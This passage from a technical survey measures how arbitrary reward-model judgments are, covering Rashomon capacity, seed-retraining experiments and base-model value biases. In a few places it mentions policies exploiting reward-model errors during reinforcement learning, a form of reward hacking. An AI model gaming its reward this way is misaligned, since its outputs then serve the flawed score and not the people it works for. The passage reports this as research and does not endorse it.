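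Rashomon Capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σₖ wₖ D(pₖ ‖ q)

Here pₖ is the distribution from model k, wₖ is the weight on that model, and q is a central distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, in bits. The calculation finds the q closest to the models' distributions for each set of weights, then picks the weights that make the remaining divergence largest.

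With two answers, the capacity ranges from 1, when all the models give the same probabilities, to 2, when one model is certain of answer 1 and another of answer 2. The near-tie above has a capacity of about 1.0002, and the serious conflict about 1.37. In the example of the brother's loan, where reward models A and B implied probabilities of 67% and 29%, it is about 1.08. Hsu and Calmon warn that capacity values can seem small even when the scores vary a lot.

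They recommend reporting multiplicity for both scores and decisions. For a reward model, the better measure depends on how a developer uses the model. Best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer, so a reversed near-tie changes the output as much as any other reversal. A near-tie matters less in reinforcement learning that uses the size of the score difference, because a small difference changes the policy only slightly, whichever answer scores higher.

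Hsu and Calmon also prove that the capacity for any one case can be determined from no more models than there are possible labels. For a preference pair, these are the two models that give answer 1 the highest and lowest probabilities. The capacity is therefore sensitive to a single extreme model and, like ambiguity, measures how much models can disagree rather than how much they typically do.

### Choosing a tolerance

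Before measuring conflict, a developer has to decide how much two models can differ in accuracy and still count as equally accurate. Any difference comes from the preference pairs on which they conflict, because on all other pairs both models are right or both are wrong.

Suppose two models disagree on 240 of 1,000 test pairs, the same 24% as in the example. If they are equally accurate in general, each of those 240 pairs is like a coin toss that decides which model is right. The difference between their numbers of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √240, or about 15.5, so 95% of the time it will be within about 30 answers, or 3 percentage points, in either direction. Reward models that score 74% and 76% on this test could easily be equally accurate. With 10,000 test pairs, the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

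Comparing the models on the same pairs makes the test more precise. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would widen the margin to about 4 points at 70% accuracy, and too many models would pass. The margin depends on how often the models conflict, so the developer needs a few trial runs to estimate it.

Researchers have used similar reasoning for classifiers. Hsu and Calmon suggest taking the tolerance from a confidence interval around the reference model's loss. Gomez and colleagues used a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions, which led them to discard 5 of their 40 retrained models. Marx and colleagues suggest a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best after deployment. These methods exclude models that are too inaccurate but not ones that beat the reference. Hsu and Calmon point out that if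 one classifier were known to be better than all the others, choosing it would be justified and not arbitrary.

If the tolerance is based on sampling error, collecting more test pairs makes the Rashomon set smaller even though the models have not changed. It is safer to report results for several tolerances, as Marx and colleagues do. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that ambiguity reached about 50% in some settings but levelled off at moderate tolerances. Where ambiguity levels off, the exact tolerance matters less.

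### Choosing what to vary

Varying a choice reveals arbitrary judgments only if nobody had a reason to make that choice one way rather than another. The random seed is clearly such a choice. In the experiments by Gomez and colleagues, it set the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data. Training a reward model from a pretrained language model involves both of these too.

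The sample of preference pairs also depends partly on chance, since the annotators could have seen other prompts or worked on other days. The choice of base model is only partly arbitrary, since developers may pick it for its price or licence. Intentional changes, such as removing labels from careless annotators, don't belong in the measurement.

Varying one random factor in training does not show how much effect the others would have. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found that some of these factors affected predictive multiplicity more than others. It also found that the size of the Rashomon set and the amount of conflict within it depended on different aspects of training, so a procedure that produces many acceptable models does not necessarily produce many conflicting judgments.

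### Sampling the models

Nobody can list every neural network in a Rashomon set, so developers have to work with a sample. The most direct method is to retrain the reward model several times with different seeds. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that this works with any type of model and dataset, and conclude that a simple version can be good enough in practice. Retraining also shows which models the developer might have deployed with a different seed.

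Retraining large models takes a lot of compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* used a shortcut with a reward model built on Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The researchers partly trained one reward model, then attached nine more output layers so that a single pass through the network produced ten scores. These ten reward models share the same internal representation of each answer, so they probably disagree less than ten fully retrained models would.

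Another approach is to resample the training data. Cooper and colleagues use the bootstrap, which creates new training sets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with replacement. They typically train 101 models this way. A bootstrap sample the same size as the original set contains, on average, only about 63% of the original examples, so the method may overstate how much models trained on fresh data would disagree. If a preference dataset contains several pairs for each prompt, it makes sense to resample prompts rather than individual pairs, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent.

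Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network, takes even less computation. Developers normally use it during training to prevent overfitting. Ganesh and colleagues describe a method that applies it to a finished model to create many variants, then approximates multiplicity from those that remain accurate enough. The method needs only one full training run, but it covers only models close to the one that run produced.

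Finally, a developer can deliberately search for models that disagree. For each case in their data, Marx and colleagues found the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the reference model's prediction on that case. They counted the case towards ambiguity if the classifier's error rate was within the tolerance. Hsu and Calmon adapted the idea to neural networks. Starting from a trained model, their algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score of one chosen label and stops when the model's loss exceeds the tolerance. Applying this to a reward model would require two searches for every preference pair, one in favour of each answer.

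Searching for models that disagree finds much more conflict than sampling models does. Marx and colleagues found 44% ambiguity and 17% discrepancy on COMPAS by exact search. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regression models with different penalties on large weights, the models within the same tolerance gave only 10% and 7%. Hsu and Calmon's search also found higher Rashomon Capacity in neural networks than sampling did with 100 models trained from different random starting weights.

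Retraining cannot prove that a judgment is safe from reversal. Marx and colleagues say that such ad hoc methods can detect multiplicity but should not be used to certify its absence. A search for equally accurate models that disagree, on the other hand, may find models that no ordinary training run would produce. A developer who reports the search result as the share of judgments decided by the random seed would therefore overstate the seed's effect.

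### Separating the sources of disagreement

If a developer changes the base model, data sample and seed all at once, they cannot tell which change contributed to the resulting disagreement. A nested design solves this. For instance, the developer could use four base models, four resampled datasets for each base model, and five seeds for each dataset, which takes 80 training runs. The developer then discards models outside the tolerance and calculates mean pairwise disagreement for three kinds of comparison.

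Suppose the results are as follows:

| Models compared | Mean pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same base model and data sample, different seeds | 12% |
| Same base model, different data samples and seeds | 17% |
| Different base models, data samples and seeds | 28% |

The seed accounts for 12 percentage points of disagreement, resampling the data adds 5, and changing the base model adds 11. Subtracting the rates is valid because, for any one preference pair, the disagreement rate is twice the variance of the models' preferences (coded as 0 or 1), and the variances from nested sources add. With so few base models and datasets, these estimates would be rough.

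Generative reward models need one more level of measurement, which compares repeated judgments of the same input by the same trained model. The developer subtracts the disagreement between these judgments from the disagreement between models trained with different seeds.

Five seeds may be enough to estimate an average rate over many preference pairs, but not to identify which pairs are arbitrary. If 10% of retrainings reverse a preference, five models will all agree on it 59% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal requires 29 models.

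### Which answers to score

A developer needs held-out preference pairs to check that the models are equally accurate and to see whether they all prefer the wrong answer, as on pair 10. The comparison should also cover the policy's own answers. Measuring disagreement on those requires no labels, so the developer can sample several answers to each prompt from the policy, both before and after training, and score them with every reward model.

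For best-of-n, it's worth recording how often the models rank the same answer first. Sixteen answers to a prompt make 120 pairs. If two reward models rank the answers identically except that they swap the top two, they disagree on only one pair in 120, or 0.8%, but best-of-n returns a different answer to the user depending on which model is used.

The plain average also treats every pair as equally important. A reversed preference between two birthday poems counts as much as one between two answers about the dose of a medicine. A developer can correct for this by giving each pair a weight that reflects its stakes:

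weighted disagreement = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where dᵢ is the chance that two models conflict on pair i and wᵢ is its weight. If pairs 7 and 8 in the example each count five times as much as the others, disagreement rises from 24% to 40%. If pairs 1 to 4 have the extra weight instead, it falls to 9%. Because the weights make such a difference, the developer should settle them before looking at the results, and publish the unweighted figure too.

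### Results from recidivism prediction

Most measurements of this kind come from tools that predict whether people will reoffend. Marx and colleagues examined eight datasets from the United States, including the COMPAS records on rearrest. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed between groups in records on violent reoffending, where the choice of model affected predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide much higher ambiguity for some groups, and the same could be true of a reward model's judgments on some topics or dialects.

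Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on resampled COMPAS data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, which makes the prediction about as reliable as a coin toss. On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. The difference suggests that the level of arbitrariness in one prediction task is a poor guide to the level in another.

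Singh and Castillo report a more reassuring result. They studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built a dataset of about 17,500 releases. Their algorithm searched for simple scoring rules that were nearly as accurate as the best one found and treated demographic groups more equally. It returned 78 models whose weights varied considerably. Even so, two models picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them.

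This agreement is far above the theoretical minimum. If the models were right about 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy of comparable models in the study, average agreement could be as low as 54%. The models mostly made the same errors, and their conflicts were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold between the two predictions. For reward models, the equivalent would be conflicts concentrated among near-ties.

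Singh and Castillo suggest that their models may have agreed more because they had to meet requirements beyond accuracy, the only requirement in earlier studies. Each model had to have similar error rates across groups, and progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score. The choice of measure also explains part of the contrast with earlier studies. In Catalonia, pairs of models agreed 91% of the time on average, but at least two models disagreed about roughly 30% of people. Average agreement barely changed when the researchers used random subsets of 5 to 25 models, as expected for a pairwise measure.

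### Results from content moderation

Gomez and colleagues studied classifiers that are closer to reward models, because they are language models fine-tuned on human judgments of text. The team took the most accurate of eight popular open models for detecting toxic language and repeated its final training 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, changing only the random seed. The 35 models that met the tolerance then classified statements from four datasets.

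At least two of the models disagreed on 34.2% of the statements, but pairs of models disagreed on only 8.3% on average. The pairwise figure is lower because most disagreements were lopsided. On a typical disputed statement, about 14% of the models gave one label and 86% gave the other. In a second experiment, with 16 models trained on a different dataset, the corresponding figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

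| Data and models | Cases with any conflict | Mean pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS rearrest, exact search of linear classifiers | 44% | not reported |
| COMPAS rearrest, sample of logistic regression models | 10% | not reported |
| Catalan prison releases, 78 scoring rules | about 30% | 9% |
| Toxic language, 35 models trained on ToxiGen | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Toxic language, 16 models trained on Jigsaw data | 23.9% | 6.9% |

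The content moderation results also show that agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. The original ToxiGen model was right on only 58.1% of statements in DynaHate, a dataset designed to be difficult for such classifiers. If the retrained models were about as accurate, their average disagreement could have been as high as 50%, but it was 8.4%. Most of their errors were probably shared, like the one on pair 10.

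Gomez and colleagues compared disagreements among the models with disagreements among human annotators. The models disagreed more often on statements that had divided the annotators, but they also disagreed on some that the annotators had labelled unanimously. Some of the arbitrariness therefore came from how the models were trained, not from doubt about how to label the statements.

### Flagging individual judgments

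Measuring conflict over a whole dataset helps a developer compare training procedures. To decide which judgments to send to a person for review, the developer needs a score for each one. The share of models that agree could serve as that score, but it discards some useful information. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines two signals instead. The first is the ensemble margin, which reflects how clearly the models' combined prediction favours one label. The second is how much each model's prediction changes under small random changes to its internal representation of the input.

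For a reward model, the margin could be the average score difference between the two answers. If two preference pairs have the same average difference, but slight disturbances often reverse the preference on one of them, the preference on that pair is more suspect.

Banerjee and colleagues tested their score on language-understanding tasks and on large language models fine-tuned to classify tabular data. The score matched established measures of multiplicity more closely than earlier consistency scores did. Checking the predictions of several models instead of one greatly reduced the number of errors that escaped review and moderately increased the number of cases sent to experts. They also prove that, under certain stability assumptions, a small group of models will probably give a high score to any case whose average score across the whole Rashomon set is high. A high score does not guarantee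 a correct prediction, so a developer would also need people to check a random sample of the judgments on which the models agree.

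## Experiments that retrain the same reward model

The most direct test for arbitrary judgments is to train the same reward model again with a new random seed and count how often the two versions prefer different answers. Few researchers have done this, and most of them were studying something else, such as how to stop policies from exploiting errors in a reward model. In the best of these experiments, two versions that differed only in their fine-tuning seed preferred different answers about 14% of the time. When the base models also came from different pretraining runs, the two versions disagreed about 20% of the time.

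### Twenty-five versions of one reward model

Both figures come from Eisenstein and colleagues, who pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). T5 is a family of language models from Google. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined each model's starting weights and which sample of a large collection of web text it learned from.

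The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same data, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, or 225 in all. The first task was to summarise Reddit posts. The second was to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, and its reward models learned from about 22,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. The third was to write summaries that were faithful to their source. Its reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text supports another, instead of from preference pairs.

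Accuracy hardly depended on the seed. The largest reward models matched the annotators on 71.4% of held-out pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the 25 versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer with a test set of 1,000 pairs would have had trouble telling most of these models apart by accuracy.

The team next sampled answers from a policy that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and had each reward model pick the best one. With two answers to choose from, the rate at which two models choose differently equals their mean pairwise disagreement. The table gives that rate and the corresponding rate for best-of-16.

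| Task and model size | Accuracy | Two answers, same pretraining | Two answers, different pretraining | Best of 16, same pretraining | Best of 16, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% | 9.6% | 18.9% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% | 11.4% | 22.0% | 34.9% | 60.6% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% | 11.5% | 19.5% | 38.0% | 59.4% |
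| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 42.1% | 58.7% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% | 14.0% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 56.4% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size. Even among reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the largest chose different answers in over 40% of cases. A user of a best-of-16 system would often have received a different answer if the developer had fine-tuned the reward model with another seed.

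When two reward models pick different answers, one answer may not be much worse than the other. Eisenstein and colleagues recorded how reward models scored each other's picks. With the largest models for summaries, a randomly drawn summary scored 0.67 on average. A model's top pick out of 16 scored 2.45 from that model, 2.26 from models with the same pretraining and 2.02 from models with different pretraining. The pick therefore kept about 76% of its apparent advantage over a random summary when models with different pretraining scored it. Many of the disagreements must therefore have been about which of several good summaries was best.

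### From averages to the share of disputed pairs

Eisenstein and colleagues report average agreement between models, not the share of answer pairs on which any of the models conflict, but the averages limit what that share can be. When five models disagree about two answers, they split either 4 to 1, in which case 40% of the possible pairings of models conflict, or 3 to 2, in which case 60% do. For the largest summary models, two versions of a reward model with shared pretraining disagreed on 14.1% of answer pairs on average, so the five versions must have split on between 24% and 35% of pairs. The range for helpfulness is almost the same.

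Across the 300 possible combinations of two models from the 25, the two disagree on average on about 21% of the pairs of summaries and 18% of the pairs of assistant answers. When the 25 models split as evenly as possible on a pair, 13 to 12, 52% of the combinations conflict. The 25 models must therefore have been less than unanimous on at least 40% of the pairs of summaries and 35% of the pairs of assistant answers. The true shares could be far higher if most of the splits were lopsided, as they were among the toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues retrained.

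The pairwise rates are still well below what independent errors would produce. If the largest summary models were as accurate on the policy's answers as on the held-out pairs, independent errors would make them disagree 41% of the time. The observed rates imply a correlation between errors of about 0.65 for models with the same pretraining and 0.46 for models with different pretraining. Jiang and colleagues found that two image classifiers disagree about as often as each is wrong. If that rule held here, models with the same pretraining would disagree 29% of the time, twice the actual rate. One likely reason for the lower rate is that people disagree about summaries, which leads retrained models to miss the same labels.

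### Why the pretraining seed matters

Fine-tuning starts from the features of text that the base model has already learned to represent. If length and specificity are correlated in the preference data, a reward model may rely on whichever one pretraining made easier to detect, and that can differ between pretraining runs. Reward models that share a base model start from the same features, so their errors overlap more.

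Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already built groups of reward models by copying one pretrained model, giving each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuning the whole network. They also varied the data by tossing a coin, for each copy, to decide whether each comparison counted twice or not at all, so each copy learned from about half of the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues cite disappointing results from this work and report that Gleave and Irving suspected their reward models were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Repeating the pretraining let Eisenstein and colleagues test that suspicion, and the table above supports it.

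The result matters to developers because they can easily repeat fine-tuning but can hardly ever repeat pretraining. Often another company did the pretraining, once, with a seed that nobody thought about. A developer who retrained the largest summary model from the same base model would see 14.1% disagreement and miss the further 7.8 percentage points that come from pretraining. For helpfulness, the hidden part is 4.8 points. (The pretraining seed also determined which text each model saw, so this part of the disagreement reflects the data sample as well as the starting weights.)

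Larger models did not disagree less. For pairs of summaries, disagreement between models with the same pretraining rose from 9.6% at the smallest size to 14.1% at the largest, even though the larger models were more accurate. The extra disagreement from using different pretraining shrank between those sizes, so the total changed little. Helpfulness showed a similar pattern. Three sizes are too few to predict what happens in models a hundred times larger, but these results give no reason to expect scale alone to make a reward model's judgments less arbitrary.

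### Disagreement during reinforcement learning

All of these figures describe answers from a policy before reinforcement learning. To see how agreement changes during reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries that scored highly with a reward model. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each post in the validation set and ranked them with pairs of reward models. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

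The average correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak. It was much lower for reward models from different pretraining runs than for those that shared a base model.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the policy's answers. Training pushes the policy towards answers that its own reward model scores highly, including ones that model overrates. Another reward model is less likely to overrate the same answers. The summaries also become less like the ones annotators compared.

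Part of the decline may also come from near-ties, which matter less than clear disagreements. A policy's outputs usually become less varied as reinforcement learning proceeds, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than five different ones. A rank correlation cannot separate this explanation from the first, but comparing the sizes of the score differences at each stage of training would help.

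### Ten output layers on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan used a method that needs less compute in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They describe ten reward models with identical configurations, trained independently on about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The ten models are actually separate output layers on one shared network built from Gemma-2B-IT. The researchers froze the network after its initial training and then adjusted only the output layers, which have 2,048 weights each.

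They scored the preferred answers in four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and calculated the variance of the ten scores for each answer. The mean variance was above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and when one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the implied probability that it is preferred is 88%. Taken at face value, these variances mean that the ten models differed greatly.

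But some of the variance may come from the constant C(x), which the training objective did not determine. The researchers therefore also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, which cancels C(x). That variance was substantial too, so the constants alone cannot explain the spread.

This check still does not show that any preferences flipped. Suppose ten reward models put the better answer ahead by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. The variance of their score differences is about 9, but all ten score the same answer higher. Estimating how often preferences flip also requires the average lead, since the same spread reverses small leads far more often than large ones. The paper does not report how often preferences flipped.

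The variances could be too low as an estimate for full retraining, because the ten models share a network. But some of the differences between their output layers may be left over from the random starting weights, because those layers trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. The paper does not report each model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the ten belong in the same Rashomon set.

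*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports the same variances and check on score differences. It adds a second group of reward models, made of twenty output layers on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. These again share one network, so they do not show what separate training runs would produce.

### Stable on validation data, unstable elsewhere

Other researchers have repeated training with several seeds to check that their results were reliable. They report accuracy rather than agreement, but a difference in accuracy implies some disagreement. If one version of a reward model gets 70% of a set of pairs right and another gets 50%, the two must prefer different answers on at least 20% of the pairs. Two versions with the same accuracy may or may not agree.

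Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. They trained each of six small base models on three sets of data (helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, and both), using three seeds for each combination. On validation data of the same kind as the training data, the spread across seeds was below 1.2 percentage points in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception, GPT-2 Large trained on both kinds of comparison, had a spread of 3.5 points.

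On other data, the seed sometimes mattered far more. The table shows results for one of the base models, SmolLM2-360M. AlpacaEval Easy consists of 100 prompts, each with one answer from a strong language model and one from a weak one. The mathematics test has 447 pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong.

| Training data for SmolLM2-360M | Validation accuracy | AlpacaEval Easy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
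| Harmlessness | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 34.7 ± 14.4 | 18.9 ± 10.5 |
| Helpfulness | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 90.3 ± 3.4 | 61.4 ± 8.8 |
| Both | 68.5 ± 0.2 | 87.0 ± 2.2 | 64.7 ± 12.5 |

Tanwar and Atanasova sometimes call these spreads variances, but the numbers only make sense as standard deviations. On a test of 100 pairs, every accuracy is a whole number of percentage points, and no three whole numbers with an average of 34.67 have a variance of 14.38.

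A standard deviation of 14.4 points across three runs means the best and worst runs were at least 25 points apart. So two reward models trained on the same data, with nearly the same validation accuracy, preferred different answers on at least a quarter of the AlpacaEval Easy prompts.

This is an example of underspecification. Comparisons about harmlessness contain little information about which of two innocuous answers is more useful, so the seed can determine which one the model scores higher. With comparisons about helpfulness, the spread on AlpacaEval Easy drops to 3.4 points, partly because an accuracy of 90% leaves less room for variation. HH-RLHF has little to do with checking mathematical solutions, and the spread on that test was large whichever comparisons the model was trained on.

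Models trained with different seeds did not always disagree on unfamiliar tests. For example, all three versions of GPT-2 Large trained on harmlessness preferred a refusal for each of the 100 offensive requests in another part of the benchmark. The individual spreads are imprecise because each combination had only three seeds. The models are also much smaller than those companies use.

### A test with larger reward models

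*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to choose which answers to compare, includes a seed test with an 8-billion-parameter base model. The researchers fine-tuned it as a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preferences come from a language model instead of human annotators. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

They trained the reward model with five different seeds and then, as a control that the other experiments lack, five more times with the same seed. Runs with the same seed can still differ slightly because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

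| Category in RewardBench 2 | Five different seeds | Same seed five times |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instructions | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all categories | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Changing the seed had a much larger effect than rounding in every category. The researchers attribute the difference to factors such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. The effect was largest for ties, a category that tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality. This fits the theory that small gaps between scores are the easiest to reverse.

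The average varied by only 1.1 points across seeds because gains in some categories offset losses in others. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the seed was unimportant, even though changing it moved the safety score by several points.

The seed can also affect which comparisons enter the training data. In another test, the researchers selected pairs five times, using a different seed each time, and trained a reward model on each dataset. When the selection rule involved chance, the standard deviation of the average score was 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 points when it did not. This suggests that the sample of comparisons can matter as much as the training seed, but five runs per rule are too few to be sure.

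### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have calculated ambiguity, discrepancy or self-consistency for reward models, although these are standard measures for classifiers. Several works, including *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), use ambiguity and discrepancy to count how many predictions flip within a Rashomon set. For reward models, the limits calculated above from Eisenstein and colleagues' averages are a loose substitute.

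The averages also do not show which judgments are arbitrary. A 14% disagreement rate could mean that nearly every preference is slightly unstable, or that most are stable and a minority are close to random. It is also unclear how many of the conflicts are near-ties. None of the experiments breaks down conflicts by topic, so nobody knows whether the seed matters more for advice about medicine or money than for the style of a summary.

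These studies also don't show which model is right when two disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues counted conflicts on answers that no annotator had compared. That was the right choice for studying what a policy would learn, but it left no labels to check the models against. They report accuracy on labelled pairs, but not how often the models disagreed on them. Tanwar and Atanasova and the *ActiveUltraFeedback* team had labels but did not compare the models' individual judgments.

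The evidence on model size is also limited. These experiments measure disagreement rates only in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the only result at 8 billion is about benchmark scores. None of the experiments covers generative reward models.

Some of this work would take little compute. Eisenstein and colleagues have published all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without repeating the pretraining. Anyone who still has several versions of a reward model from an earlier seed test could score the same answers with each version and publish which answer each version prefers in every pair.

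## Comparisons of reward models built on different base models

Developers choose among base models from different companies, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. These models differ in far more than the pretraining seed that Eisenstein and colleagues varied. They were trained on different text, and most have already had some training in following instructions before developers turn them into reward models.

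Some studies compare released reward models, which developers use but which differ in preference data, size and accuracy as well as base model. Others train new reward models on the same preference pairs and change only the base model. These studies can attribute differences to the base model, but they cover fewer and mostly smaller models.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten openly released reward models that scored well on RewardBench, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, including whole words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of code. Gemma has about 256,000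 of them and Llama 3 about 128,000. This method ranked every one-token answer, so the researchers did not have to guess which answers to test.

One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code.

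Some of these differences are smaller than the rankings suggest. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" a score of 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means only a 53% chance that a person would prefer "freedom" to "LOVE". Lower-case "love" scored 2.28, which raises the chance to 75%. Writing "love" in capitals raised the score by almost as much as replacing it with "freedom".

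To find out why the rankings differed, the team compared each pair of reward models' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The team then tested whether models with the same base model had more similar rankings. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that 27% of the variance in token-rank differences was associated with the base model (R² = 0.27).

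That figure is for the base model alone. The 2025 analysis also included the developer, the number of parameters and the model's RewardBench leaderboard position. With all four factors in one regression, leaderboard position accounted for almost all of the variance that the others had explained, and the base model's contribution was no longer significant at the 5% level. A stepwise regression kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position.

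These factors are hard to separate with only ten models. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth on the leaderboard. All six Llama-based models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and ranked between tenth and twentieth. Comparing Gemma with Llama therefore largely meant comparing big, high-ranking models with smaller, lower-ranking ones.

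### Agreement with people and between models

The 2025 study also compared the reward models with people. Christian and colleagues collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, such as people or concepts, and asks which they rank higher. They then had the reward models score the same items, more than 7,000 in all, as answers to a similar question. The correlation between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. The correlation between two reward models' rankings averaged 0.55.

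Kendall's τ can be converted into the measure of disagreement used for preference pairs. If there are no ties, two rankings disagree on the order of a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of all pairs. Two reward models therefore disagreed on about 22% of pairs, and a reward model disagreed with the human ranking on about 35%.

The human comparison is a weak test of accuracy because the website's users are not a representative sample, saw pictures that the reward models did not, and answered a different question. But the two figures together suggest that the models differed from the human ranking in many of the same ways. For example, people ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average.

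The models also share some more troubling differences from human rankings. People ranked "Black people" at about 200th, but its average rank among the reward models was about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may be the cause, because the answers that annotators reject often refer to minority groups. These were leading models on RewardBench, so a high benchmark score does not rule out this kind of social bias. The bias may not be arbitrary either, since choosing another of the ten models might not remove it.

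### Words of agency and words of communion

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested whether the contrast between "freedom" and "love" was part of a wider pattern. Psychologists often divide human concerns into agency, which covers individual goals and abilities, and communion, which covers relationships with others. The researchers took 263 words for these concerns from a dictionary validated by psychologists. They had the same ten reward models score the words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

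Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect what the models treat as good. The averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If both groups of ranks followed bell curves with equal spread, a random rank from the group that favours a type of word would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

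The gap was clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for best-of-n. The ten top-scoring tokens of Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Those of Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words on average.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave more mixed results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also gave the higher ranks when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks "authority" highly as an answer to both questions may be giving the word a high score regardless of the question.

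The 54 prompts also cover only two questions, each worded 27 ways by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time" and three ways of requesting a one-word answer. They show that the result does not depend on exact wording, but they don't test whether it extends to other subjects.

### The same difference before preference training

If reward models inherit this tendency, it should already be present in the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, both before and after instruction tuning. The difference therefore appeared before reward model training on preference pairs.

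They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other, apart from a constant for each prompt.

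The raw ratio is misleading for very unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the ratio is 1,000, but neither model would ever produce the token. The team therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

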